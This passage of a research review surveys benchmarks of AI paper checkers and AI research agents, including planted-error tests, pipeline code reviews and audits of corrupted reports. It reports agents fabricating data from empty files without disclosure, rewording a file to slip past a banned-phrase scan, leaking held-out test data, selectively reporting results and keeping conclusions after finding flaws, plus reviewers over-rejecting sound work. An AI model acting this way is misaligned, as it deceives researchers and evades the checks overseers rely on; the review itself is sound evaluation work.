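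The first reasoning models, from early 2025, found about 30 percent of the planted errors. By February 2026 the best models found about five in six, and in July 2026 Codex 5.6 Sol became the first to reach 99 percent. The lowest price of finding half of the errors fell by a factor of about 90 in a year. Groups of models, most of them free to download, were among the best-value checkers.

The 99 percent recall applies to papers with one planted error each. Recall fell when a paper contained several, as it did when *Beyond Single Bugs* planted up to nine security flaws in a file. This matters for the project's own 1,000 papers, because an AI system that makes one mistake in a paper may well make others. The figure also covers only errors on the CRED list, which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott do not claim is complete and expect to keep revising.

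They also measured precision, the share of objections that are correct, by having an expert judge the objections. For this they used an earlier model, Codex 5.5, because it had the best recall when they chose it. The 99 percent recall and the precision results therefore belong to different checkers and can't be combined to describe one.

If a checker's confidence scores were reliable, people could save a lot of work by skipping the papers with high-confidence results. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found the scores too poorly calibrated for this, so people can't yet use them to decide which papers still need a human reader, even if the checker misses very few errors.

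### Why other tests give much lower rates

Some tests from the same period seem to conflict with these results. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) trained an AI reviewer that found 27 percent of the errors in a set of altered papers, while the best competing system found 21 percent. ProReviewer uses a small model, with 8 billion parameters, which explains some of the difference. Differences in the kinds of error probably explain much of the rest.

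For *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), Dycke and Gurevych altered papers so that their results no longer supported their conclusions. To find these errors, a reviewer has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim, because checking sums or looking for values that disagree won't reveal them. Dycke and Gurevych compared AI reviews of the original and altered papers and found that the errors had no significant effect on the reviews. Most of Baxt's human reviewers also failed to notice an unsupported conclusion.

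Detection rates also depend on what testers count as finding an error. In *FLAWS* (2025), Xi, Rao and colleagues planted errors that undermined a paper's main claims, then asked models for a ranked list of suspicious passages. GPT-5, the best of five models, included the planted error in its top ten passages 39 percent of the time. A model could be wrong about nine of the ten and still succeed. Fang and colleagues were stricter and counted an error only if ProReviewer identified it in the final review, which leaves less room for guesses.

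A system built for one set of errors may do badly on another. Tu and colleagues (2026) released an error detector with *PaperAudit-Bench*, a benchmark of planted errors in machine-learning papers. When Zubeldia and colleagues ran the detector on their own set of machine-learning papers, it found 2.8 percent of the errors. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found 1.7 percent. Training on real reviews teaches a model to write like a reviewer, and the human experiments suggest that reviewers fail to mention most errors.

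### 872 errors in astrophysics

In November 2026, a widely shared post by Casey Handmer claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. Nobody had planted these errors, so there was no answer key, and every objection needed an expert to judge it. (*To Err Is Human (2025)* had earlier run an AI checker on published AI papers.)

The post referred to an audit of about 50,000 papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that the audit only searched most of them for things like plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, and found very little. The AI examined only 659 papers in detail, starting with the 200 most cited, and all 872 claimed errors came from those 659.

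Durrett is a computer scientist, so he asked Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to look at a few of the claims about papers Torrey knew. The first concerned simulations of how the chemical composition of galaxies changes with their mass. The AI objected that the simulations matched observations only if you mixed different ways of calibrating the measurements. Torrey thought the paper's claim of a match was perhaps generous, but that the evidence supported it and it was not an error. The AI's proposed correction relied too heavily on one calibration, which astronomers generally avoid using alone because individual calibrations are uncertain.

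Durrett concludes that many of the 872 errors the AI reported are its own mistakes. Torrey's examples show that some are, but Torrey chose familiar papers, and the examples are too few to show whether the AI was wrong about a tenth of its objections or most of them. Handmer could have estimated the share of false alarms to within about 14 percentage points by asking astrophysicists to judge 50 of the 872, chosen at random.

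Many false alarms would not be surprising. If the AI considered 50 claims in each of the 659 papers, nearly all the claims were sound, and it wrongly objected to 2 percent of the sound ones, it would have raised about 660 false alarms. The first claimed error was also a matter of judgement, the kind of objection on which the three AI judges in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* often disagreed.

In a smaller test with better results, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen papers in familiar areas of research (*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*). The AI reported mistakes in five papers. Each report concerned a specific mathematical step, and Castillo-Ramirez, a specialist, confirmed all five before publishing the count. One mistake was in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, in a calculation that had seemed doubtful for some time. Five correct reports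 out of five are still compatible with a false-alarm share of up to 45 percent.

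## Do checks catch defects planted in an agent's code and records?

Someone who reviews a paper sees only the final write-up of an analysis. When an AI agent does the analysis, it also leaves code and often a log of every step, so a checker can compare what the agent reported with what it ran.

### Sixty-five defects in an X-ray toolkit

Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, planted defects in the toolkit of an AI pipeline that analyses data from IXPE, a satellite that measures the polarization of X-rays. When the pipeline's agents lack a tool, one of them writes it, and the new tool must pass seven automatic checks. These run the tool's own tests twice and require the same outcome, and they confirm that the code parses, that the necessary files are present, and that the numbers the tool returns appear in the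 pipeline's records. They also reject empty placeholder functions and scan the text for 35 phrases that often accompany invented results, such as "fake data" and "for now".

A language model then reviews the code. It comes from a different provider than the model that wrote the tool, because models from the same provider might share blind spots. The reviewer receives the instructions for the tool, the new code and the results of the automatic checks. It has no memory of earlier submissions, because such reviewers become more lenient when told that the code is already approved.

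Zhou put each of 65 defects into a separate copy of the toolkit and sent it through both stages, along with 69 clean changes.

| Planted defect | Number | Stopped by automatic checks | Stopped by the review | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented values, with a banned phrase | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Invented values, without a banned phrase | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong result that the tool's tests expose | 4 | 4 | – | 0 |
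| Wrong result that the tool's tests miss | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Tests that check nothing | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Hidden limit, such as a plausible fixed constant | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Missing test file or tool description | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Built to evade the automatic checks | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| All defects | 65 | 18 | 46 | 1 |
| Clean changes | 69 | 0 | 40 | 29 |

How well automatic checks catch faults depends on the tests that come with a tool. Zhou planted each of four faults twice: a flipped sign in the polarization angle, a confusion of degrees with radians, a calibration from the wrong period, and bin edges shifted by half a bin. The automatic checks stopped all four when the tool came with a test that exposed the fault, but none when the test missed it.

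The phrase scan has a similar weakness. It stopped six of the eight inventions that contained a banned phrase and none of the six without one. In one real session, the scan rejected a test file for containing the word "synthetic", so the agent reworded the text. The reviewing model then approved the tests, although they still wrote hand-picked values into data files.

The review stopped 46 of the 47 defects that reached it, but the true miss rate could still be as high as 11 percent. Some of the defects may also have been easier for the reviewer to catch. Of the 15 wrong results that the tests missed, 11 were realistic because they copied errors from real analyses, but a similar model had already objected to those errors.

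### Removing one check at a time

Zhou repeated the test with individual checks switched off. Without the review, 46 of the 65 defects got through, one fewer than had passed the automatic checks in the main run. Without the phrase scan, or without the tools' own tests, none got through, compared with one in the main run. Removing a check cannot have made the pipeline stricter; in both runs, the reviewing model rejected the defect it had approved in the main run, although the package was the same. A difference of one defect between single runs therefore means very little.

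The reviewing model also caught every defect that the missing check would have stopped, so these automatic checks added nothing to the detection rate. They are still useful as a first filter that takes little compute, because they stopped 18 defects before the review and let all 69 clean changes through. In ordinary use, however, they rejected 68 of 386 submissions from agents writing tools, mostly because of the phrase scan, and some of those rejections were mistaken.

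The choice of reviewing model mattered much more. Zhou gave the 47 remaining defects and the 69 clean changes to eight models from five providers. Each model detected between 31 and 46 of the defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the clean changes. The three GPT models found the most defects and rejected the most clean changes. Zhou chose GPT-5.6 Sol, which detected 46 defects and rejected 40 clean changes. The GPT models also gave different verdicts when they reviewed the same clean package ten times.

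### When the objection to a clean change is right

GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 40 of the 69 clean changes, or 58 percent. Whenever the GPT models rejected a clean change, they judged its tests inadequate. Zhou says most of the objections were about real weaknesses in the tests or code, so it's debatable whether these rejections were false alarms.

An accurate remark about a weak test can help a programmer improve code that already gives the right answer, but in this pipeline the review decides whether a tool can be used, and an agent has only five attempts to get it approved. In one run, the reviewing model rejected all five versions of a tool over issues such as the reuse of old output files. The pipeline then recovered only 8 of 14 published measurements, while two other runs with the same models recovered all 14.

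If defects were rare, most objections would be to sound work, as with the balance reports. If one tool in ten were defective, only about one rejection in six would be of a defective tool.

It would be clearer to report both the share of clean changes that the checker blocks and the share of its objections that are untrue. Zhou's 58 percent is the first. The second is probably much lower, but someone would have to judge each objection to measure it.

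Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had the same difficulty when testing an AI auditor on reported results and datasets. Some of the auditor's objections to supposedly clean items identified real defects that Dong had accidentally introduced while preparing them. A measured false-alarm rate can therefore include correct detections of the tester's own mistakes.

The wording of the task also affects what an auditor flags. In another of Dong's tests, the auditor read programs that each carried out one step of a research problem. Over eight readings, it objected at least once to 68.7 percent of the correct programs, sometimes because a single step did not solve the whole problem. Dong then rewrote the task description to say clearly that the program only had to do one step. The share of the same correct programs that drew an objection fell to 36.0 percent, but detection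 of faulty programs also fell, from 87.7 to 72.8 percent.

### The objection has to name the defect

A detection should count only if the checker names the planted defect, because a strict reviewer can reject a faulty tool without noticing the fault. A reviewer that rejected 58 percent of changes at random would stop about 27 of Zhou's 47 defects. Rejection for the wrong reason is especially likely here because many of the defects came with poor tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol objected to poor tests in the clean changes.

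The language model that judged the reasons for Zhou's 46 rejections found that 44 named the defect. Counting only those lowers the review's detection rate from 98 to 94 percent. Across all eight reviewing models, 295 of 308 rejections named the defect, so strictness alone cannot explain these results.

Older models did much worse in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026). Jin and Chen took more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and asked five models to judge whether the code met the requirement without running it. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26 percent of the correct solutions when it only had to answer yes or no, and 73 percent when it also had to explain its answer and fix any fault. The longer prompt stopped it from accepting faulty solutions, but it had accepted only 2 percent of them with the shorter prompt. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's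 rejection rate for correct solutions rose less, from 26 percent to 36 percent.

Nearly half of the explanations for rejecting correct code were broad claims that the logic was wrong, often without an example of an input that would make the code fail. Another 14 percent were complaints about a requirement that wasn't in the task.

The models also sometimes rejected faulty code for the wrong reason. When GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly rejected a solution, they described the symptom (for example, that the program would give a wrong answer) correctly at least 92 percent of the time. They identified the right type of bug only 58 to 75 percent of the time, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

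That may be too harsh on the models. In one example, a function for counting digits stopped when the number reached 12 instead of 0. The reviewing model identified the faulty condition and gave the correct stopping value, 0. But it classified the problem as missing logic, while the answer key listed it as a wrong value, so the explanation counted as a mismatch. It would probably have passed Zhou's test, which required only that the reviewer name the defect.

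A referee that correctly identifies a flaw can still raise a false alarm by repeating the objection after the flaw is corrected. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall in which AI agents ran a scientific journal. Referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts. They raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because the authors had disclosed the limitation. To detect such false alarms, a tester needs a corrected version of each faulty item as well as unrelated clean ones.

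### Corrupted claims in a research record

An agent's report can misstate what its code found. *DiscoveryAgent* tested whether GPT-5.6 models, acting as auditors, notice this when they have the full research record, including every query, result and version of the code. In each of five rounds, Claude models corrupted a different selection of 25 claims out of 50 from a report on classifying variable stars. The corruptions included changed numbers and sample sizes, exaggerated effects, removed limitations and claims of validation steps that never happened.

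The best auditor had an F1 score of 0.965 with the record and 0.268 with only the report. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of objections that are correct, and is 1 when both are perfect. An auditor whose objections were all correct would score 0.268 by finding about 4 of the 25 corrupted claims.

The auditors' success also depended on how the records were organised. They did worse on the same test with reports from two other AI systems, whose records were harder to search. One of those reports gave the share of stars with data in a certain colour band as 58.7 percent instead of 44.3. Only three of six audits caught this, because the true figure was not in the data summary but in another file that the summary pointed to. In another case, the corrupted report omitted a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed the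 omission because the evidence was scattered across several experiments. The team that ran the comparison also built the system with the best score, although it used the same auditing setup for all three.

These corruptions changed only the report, so the correct information was still in the record. The test measures whether an auditor can find a contradiction between the two, and doesn't cover errors that appear in both.

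### Eight researchers and one hour

*DiscoveryAgent* also tested human reviewers with the corrupted paper described earlier. Language models suggested 75 errors, and the 36 planted were those left after removing the easy ones, the duplicates and those that nobody could reasonably find in the time allowed. Eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to look for the errors. All of them had the paper and code, and four also had the research record and an AI audit agent that could search it.

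| Average per person | With the audit agent | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 8.25 | 5.25 |
| Different planted errors found | 3.50 | 0.25 |

Participants reported 33 problems when they had the audit agent, and 14 of these matched a planted error. Without the agent, they reported 21 problems, and only 1 matched. Some of the other problems may have been real errors that had not been planted. Even with the agent, each participant found only about a tenth of the planted errors on average.

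A study of eight people can reveal a large difference but can't measure it precisely. There are 70 ways to divide eight people into two groups of four, so even if everyone with the audit agent had found more errors than everyone without it, a split that extreme in either direction would happen by chance one time in 35. The 14-fold difference in errors found depends on a single error that one person in the group without the agent noticed. If that group had found two more, the ratio would have been less than 5.

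The group without the audit agent was not allowed to use any AI tools, so even with more participants, the study couldn't separate the benefit of this agent and its records from the benefit of having any AI assistant. That would take a third group with an ordinary coding agent, the paper and the code.

An audit agent also found a serious error that nobody had planted. The AI system had downloaded the data reserved for its final test, and the agent identified the round of research in which this happened. The researchers went back to an earlier saved state, blocked the download and repeated the later work.

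### Leakage and selective reporting

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two systems that carry out machine-learning projects and write papers about them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. In one test, they planted faults in the data by reversing 20 or 30 percent of the labels used for the final evaluation, so a program could legitimately score only about 80 or 70 percent. The AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 100 percent in 3 of 20 runs. It had used only part of the supplied data or had made up its own, and its papers did not always disclose this.

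In another test, each system chose from five candidate experiments. Reversing the order of their test scores gave the best test score to the candidate with the worst training and validation results. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that candidate before the reversal, but chose it 49 percent of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1 to 10 percent. A system that uses test scores to decide what to report will make its methods look better than they are.

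Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model could detect four kinds of problem in finished projects. Two of these, leakage and metric misuse, were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them by hand. To plant leakage, in which test data influence training, they changed the code to include the test data in the training set and edited the logs to match. Metric misuse means reporting a measure that makes the result look better instead of one that suits the research goal.

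The test for each problem used 200 projects, half of which had the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash was told which problem to look for and answered yes or no. The last two columns are for reviews with the logs and code. The false-alarm rate is the share of projects without the problem that the model flagged.

| Problem | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
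|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

With the paper alone, the model did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Adding the logs and code improved accuracy most for leakage. A paper can look the same whether or not the test data were in the training set, but the code shows the difference. The model received the logs and code together, so these results don't show how much each contributed. A stronger model might raise fewer false alarms, but it still couldn't detect a defect from a paper that contains no evidence of it.

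### What code and logs add

Logs let a checker compare the report with what the agent did, and a program can do this automatically when the error is a mismatch. Dong tested a program that traces each number in a report to its source. It flagged all 49 cases in which the report, the results file and the run log disagreed, but none of the 25 in which all three contained the same wrong result. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25 and correctly described the fault in 21. Zhou's pipeline also traces reported numbers to their sources, but Zhou warns that this doesn't establish whether a number is correct.

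A checker has to examine the code to find an error that the report and the logs share. AI reviewers may have their clearest advantage over people in checking code. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) collected 45 scientists' opinions of AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Several scientists specifically praised the code checking, and one thought it was the only thing the AI had done better than the human reviewers.

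Running the code can also test a reviewer's objections. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, Jin and Chen ran both versions on a set of tests. They overturned the rejection if the two versions behaved the same or if only the fix failed. On one set of tasks, this reduced the average share of correct programs rejected from 55 to 16 percent, though a few more faulty programs were accepted. Maier reports that an editor at the AI agents' journal turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor.

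## Can an AI agent's analysis recover a hidden truth?

An agent that does an analysis itself has to get the answer right, notice when something is wrong and act on what it notices. It can be good at one of these and bad at the others. Suppose the laboratory gives an agent the five balance readings, the wrong calibration constant of 0.51 and a reading for the reference weight stamped 50 grams. The agent might ignore the reference weight and report 102 grams for the 100-gram block. It might write in its log that the reference weight measured 51 grams but still report 102. Or it might correct the constant and report 100. Anyone who sees only the reported weight can't tell the first two cases apart.

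### One public dataset and many sealed ones

*HEP-Ex-Bench* measures whether agents get the answer right. Its four tasks use simulated data from CMS, a large detector at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. In one task, the agent must find the Higgs boson's mass and its signal strength, the rate at which Higgs bosons appear compared with the standard prediction. In another, it must find the Higgs boson's width, which depends on how quickly the particle decays. In the other two, it must find corrections to the detector's measurements of electrons and muons, and of jets (sprays of particles).

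The agent gets a description of the task, a list of required outputs, one public dataset and a simulation of the detector at its standard settings. It has up to 7.5 hours to write an analysis pipeline and may look up published methods on the web. The testers then freeze the pipeline and run it offline on 10 to 40 sealed datasets, depending on the task.

In the Higgs mass task, the testers vary the planted mass and signal strength, and some sealed datasets contain no Higgs bosons. Besides the standard detector settings, they use twelve altered versions that shift and blur the particles' momenta and change how often the detector identifies the particles. The amount of background fluctuates by more than the whole signal, so the size of a dataset doesn't show whether it contains a signal.

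A shift in the measured momenta looks like a different Higgs mass, just as the wrong constant looked like a heavier block. The pipeline therefore needs an equivalent of the stamped reference weight. Physicists use the Z boson, which often decays into a pair of electrons or muons and whose mass they know very precisely. If its measured mass is too high in a dataset, the pipeline can correct the momenta before measuring the Higgs mass.

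Varying the hidden truth across datasets exposes shortcuts that would work on a single one. The real Higgs boson has a mass of about 125 GeV (a unit used in particle physics), so an agent could skip the measurement and report that figure. That answer would be wrong by 10 GeV on a dataset with a planted mass of 115 GeV. An agent could also tune its analysis to the quirks of the public dataset, but this would bias its results on the others.

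A lucky guess is also unlikely to work many times in a row. In a simplified simulation, the testers compared seven faulty strategies with a sound expert analysis. A faulty strategy beat the expert up to 35 percent of the time with one dataset, about 3 percent or less with ten, and less than 0.5 percent with twenty.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that took a shortcut of this kind. The agent had to learn from examples how to solve a set of equations, but the instructions for one equation included the formula for its exact solution. The agent submitted that formula without reading the training data, and its error was almost zero. The same formula would have failed on a sealed dataset with a different solution.

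### Scoring the value and the uncertainty together

The testers compare each pipeline with an expert reference analysis, which follows published CMS methods and runs on the same datasets. For one measured quantity in one dataset, the penalty is

ln(σ/σ_ref) + (z² − 1)/2,

where σ is the uncertainty from the agent's analysis, σ_ref is the reference's uncertainty and z is the pull, the error divided by σ. Lower is better. Apart from constants, this is half of the main loss in the FAIR Universe weak-lensing challenge.

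Suppose the reference uncertainty on the Higgs mass is 0.2 GeV. The table shows the penalty for an agent that states an uncertainty half as large, equally large or twice as large.

| Distance from the true mass | States 0.1 GeV | States 0.2 GeV | States 0.4 GeV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 GeV | −1.19 | −0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 GeV | 0.81 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 GeV | 6.81 | 1.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 GeV | 16.81 | 4 | 1.32 |

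In the middle column, the logarithm is zero and the pulls are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The penalty rises quickly because it depends on the square of the pull. An agent that understates its uncertainty scores well when its estimate is very close to the truth and very badly otherwise. As in the weak-lensing challenge, the average penalty is lowest when the stated uncertainty matches the typical error. If both are 0.2 GeV here, the average penalty is 0.

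The top row also shows why one dataset is not enough. If 125 GeV were the only planted mass, an agent that recited 125 ± 0.2 GeV would have a penalty of −0.5, better than the average of 0 for an honest analysis with the same uncertainty.

A pipeline that returns no result gets roughly the same penalty as one that reports the middle of the allowed range with a very wide uncertainty. For the Higgs mass, this penalty is about 4.5, slightly worse than the penalty for a pull of 3 at the reference's precision.

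A small bias is hard to see in one dataset because it looks like chance. The testers therefore average the penalties over all N datasets and add

(z*² − 1)/(2N).

Here z* is the pull of the combined result. To calculate it, the testers take a weighted average of the errors from all the datasets and divide it by the uncertainty of that average.

Suppose a pipeline measures 40 datasets with the same uncertainty, and every result is too high by half a standard error on top of the usual random scatter. This bias raises the average penalty by only 0.125. The uncertainty of the average result is √40 times smaller than that of a single result, so z* is about 3.2, and the extra term adds another 0.125 on average. The number of datasets cancels out, so the extra term always doubles the expected penalty for a bias that all the datasets share.

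The testers also add smaller penalties for flaws in the method, such as a statistical model that doesn't fit the data or a report that doesn't match the model. They convert the total penalty Δ into a score, e^(−2Δ), and divide it by the reference's score. If the uncertainties are accurate and the method has no other flaws, a score of 50 percent means the analysis is as precise as the reference would be with half the data. The shared bias in the example would reduce a perfect score to 61 percent. Typical pulls of 2 instead of 1, at the reference's precision, would reduce it to 5 percent.

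### Planting faults to test the score

*HEP-Ex-Bench* also tested its own scoring with planted errors. Most of the flawed analyses it submitted were copies of the expert reference with one thing changed. These are some of the scores for the Higgs mass task.

| Planted fault | Score relative to the reference |
|---|---|
| States three times the right uncertainty | 88% |
| Ignores part of the data | 76% |
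| Understates its uncertainty | 34% |
| Skips the calibration of electrons and muons | 4% |
| Crashes on more than half of the datasets | 1% |
| Reports a memorised value | less than 1% |

The first score is surprisingly high, since the formula alone would give about 27 percent. This is probably because the testers calculate the uncertainty for this task from the statistical model that the pipeline delivers, not from the agent's report, so an exaggeration in the report hardly lowers the score.

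On the task of calibrating electrons and muons, an analysis with fabricated measurements still scored 69 percent. Every faulty analysis scored below the reference, as intended, but a moderately high total doesn't rule out a serious fault. The parts of the score are more informative. When the team relabelled as passes a fifth of the particles that had failed an identification test, the pulls were large only for the corrections that depended on those particles.

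### Sixty percent of the expert's score

The team tested eleven models, each with nine sessions per task. Gemini 4 Argon averaged the highest score across the four tasks, 60 percent of the expert reference, with an uncertainty of 8 percentage points. GPT 6 Astra scored 38 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 31 percent. None of the three models with downloadable weights scored above 10 percent.

On three of the tasks, no session matched the reference. Six sessions did better than the reference on the jet task, all by Gemini 4 Argon. Their corrections to the jet energy were about as close to the truth as the expert's, but the agent reported only about half as much uncertainty. The expert's uncertainty was larger mainly because it allowed for different physics models, and the physics model did not vary across the sealed datasets. That caution could be justified in a real experiment, so these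 six sessions are only weak evidence that the agent's analysis would be better on real data.

The same model's results varied greatly between sessions. On the Higgs mass task, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 89 percent in its best session but 49 percent on average. Scores in three sessions with the same prompt and settings ranged from 8 to 89 percent. A laboratory that tried the agent only once could therefore badly misjudge its ability.

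More detailed prompts and longer reasoning did not reliably improve the results. The most detailed prompt included a warning that the detector's response might differ from the simulation, with an explanation of how to correct for it. Averaged over the five leading models, results were no better with this prompt than with one that gave only some background, and on the Higgs mass task the shortest prompt did best. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 11 percent or less in all three low-effort sessions and did better at the default reasoning level. Above that level there was no clear gain, although the highest setting cost twice as much per session.

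The agents were overconfident far more often than overcautious. Their stated uncertainties were often as small as the expert's, but their errors were larger. A large pull can come from a bias or an understated uncertainty, but in both cases the stated range is too narrow to cover the error.

Many of the Higgs mass sessions with poor results also failed a test of whether their statistical model fitted the data. This test doesn't require knowing the hidden truth, so a pipeline could run it on every new dataset and warn the user when the fit is bad. Whether an agent gives such a warning is separate from whether its answer is right.

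### Errors without a warning

*Plausible but Wrong* looked at both questions using CMBAgent, a system of cooperating AI agents for cosmology. In fourteen of the tasks, the system had to write code for CAMB, a program that calculates patterns in the oldest light in the universe. The testers knew the correct output, so they could tell code that failed from code that ran but gave wrong numbers.

| System | Score, out of 1 | Typical failure |
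|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | about 0 | 91% of trials produced no valid output |
| CMBAgent without CAMB's documentation | 0.15 | 47% of trials used mostly correct settings but produced wrong numbers |
| CMBAgent with the documentation | 0.85 | Two of the fourteen tasks nearly always failed |

The second system could try again when its code crashed. This got rid of many crashes, but often replaced them with wrong results that gave no sign of failure. The documentation made the biggest difference, though it didn't prevent every silent error. In one task, most trials left out a single setting, which made their results wrong by a factor of about 100,000.

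Four other tasks resembled real research, with up to five trials each. One asked the agent to use exploding stars to measure the share of dark energy in the universe and the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands. All four completed trials gave almost exactly the published share of dark energy. But these data alone can't determine the Hubble constant, because a star that looks faint may be either far away or dim. The agent reported a value anyway, and its uncertainty only reflected the range of 50 to 90 that the analysis had allowed from the start.

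*Plausible but Wrong* calls the fit for the Hubble constant unauthorised, but the prompt in its appendix includes an explicit request for it. The agent's mistake was to present the result as a measurement without explaining the problem.

In another task, the agent had to find the mass of the dark matter around a galaxy. Its five answers differed by a factor of nearly 1,000, and none was close to the published value. In three trials, it also gave implausible values for how strongly the dark matter is concentrated towards the galaxy's centre. Two were too low, and one was at the upper limit that the analysis allowed. The agent mentioned in one trial that its plot had an odd shape, but it did not warn in any of them that its answer might be unreliable. The user could have found the problem by running the agent twice, without knowing the right answer.

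The agent failed to report known problems in all four research tasks. Four tasks is a small sample, and GPT-4o-mini, the model in the CAMB tests, is now very old, so these failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. The research tasks also used published values as the truth, and an agent could have known these in advance, unlike values that the testers had planted and kept secret.

### Answers from shuffled data

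A good agent should also recognise when there is nothing to find. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*. To make clean controls, they shuffled every column of their tables separately, which kept each column's values but removed any relation between the columns.

The team used eleven real datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. GPT-5.2-Codex answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). It analysed each real dataset 100 times and its shuffled version 100 times. Between runs, the team made changes that should not affect the answer, such as adding irrelevant columns, replacing column names with generic ones or stating that the user expected a yes.

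Rewolinski and colleagues then applied two checks. The "Yes check" tests whether the average answer on the real data is clearly above 50. The "Overlap check" measures how much the distributions of answers on the real and shuffled data overlap, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The team required a result below 0.2. An agent that says yes to everything would pass the Yes check but fail the Overlap check.

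The abstract says that a positive conclusion was not well supported for 6 of the 11 datasets, but the agent's average answer was already no for five of those six. It leaned towards yes for the sixth, a dataset on schools in California, where the average answer was 55.8 and the overlap was 0.28. The individual answers for that dataset varied widely, so a user who ran the agent once could easily have received a confident yes. The agent also leaned towards yes for the other five datasets, and all of these passed both checks.

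The team also planted signals of known strength by replacing the outcome in each dataset with an artificial one. The other columns explained 0, 1 or 10 percent of the variation in this artificial outcome. As the signal grew, the agent's answers generally moved towards yes. On two datasets they moved towards no, which was correct because the question asked about an effect in the direction opposite to the planted one.

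These checks can catch an agent that responds to noise, but not one that misinterprets a real pattern. Suppose children in small classes get better marks only because small classes are more common in rich districts. An agent that credits class size would report an effect in the real data. Shuffling would remove the link between class size and marks, so the agent would report no effect in the shuffled data and pass both checks. The checks could miss a wrong calibration constant in the original table in the same way.

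Rewolinski and colleagues found that the agent's stated confidence poorly predicted whether it would reach the same conclusion when run again, so repeated runs were still needed.

### Reports from empty files

An agent given an empty file can't get the answer right, so the test is whether it notices and stops. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models three tasks with missing data. One file was supposed to contain sensor readings from industrial machines but had only column headings. Another contained ocean measurements with many empty cells, and the third was a record of electricity use with gaps.

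Each model did each task three times under two versions of the instructions. One version forbade the agent from stopping because of errors, missing data or uncertainty. The other left out this ban and similar pressure to finish.

| | With the ban on stopping | Without the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Made up data | 36 of 63 runs (57%) | 35 of 63 runs (56%) |
| Made up data without disclosing it | 13 of 63 runs (21%) | 2 of 63 runs (3%) |

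Removing the ban made the agents much more honest about the invented data, but it hardly changed how often they invented it. The task still called for a full report, and the new instructions didn't present reporting a failure as a good result, so the experiment doesn't show what agents would do if clearly told they could stop.

The 57 percent figure depends heavily on which tasks and models Yang and colleagues chose. With the ban, six of the seven models made up data in every run on the sensor and ocean tasks, and in no run on the electricity task. Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that all seven models made up data, but their run-by-run results show that GPT-5.2 never did, with either version of the instructions.

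In one undisclosed case, the sensor file had no rows, but Claude 4.6 Sonnet reported loading 2,400 from it. It then gave average vibrations and temperatures, named four machines that didn't appear in the file, and recommended a maintenance schedule for them. A reviewer who saw only the report would have had little reason to doubt it, but would have found the problem immediately by opening the file.

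An agent that discloses it made up the data has evidently noticed that the real data are missing. A reader can then ignore the results, provided the disclosure is easy to find. But Yang and colleagues saw agents put such warnings in a separate section and leave the main findings and recommendations unchanged.

In some of the benchmark's other tasks, an agent noticed a problem and explained it away. In data on how flame speed depends on pressure, the speed jumped from about 19.5 to 32.5 centimetres per second, against the expected trend. Kimi 2.5 Pro noticed the jump, removed that part of the data and got an almost perfect fit to the rest. It then described the jump as a sign of two types of combustion and offered four physical explanations, without considering a measurement error.

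The researchers labelled the runs themselves and didn't measure how well different people agreed on the labels. That matters less when identifying an empty file than when judging whether an explanation is reasonable. In a broader test of 18 model variants, *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* found that models under the strongest pressure failed about a third of the decisions that tested research integrity. Larger model size and better reasoning did not reliably reduce these failures.

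### Flaws found and left in

Fei and colleagues examined what agents do about problems in their own research. They made 100 tasks, most of them from recently published papers, and gave each to eight combinations of a language model and the software that runs it. The agents had to plan a study, carry it out, write a report and review their own work. In 660 of the 800 runs (82.5 percent), the agent identified a serious flaw during its review but still reported the original conclusion.

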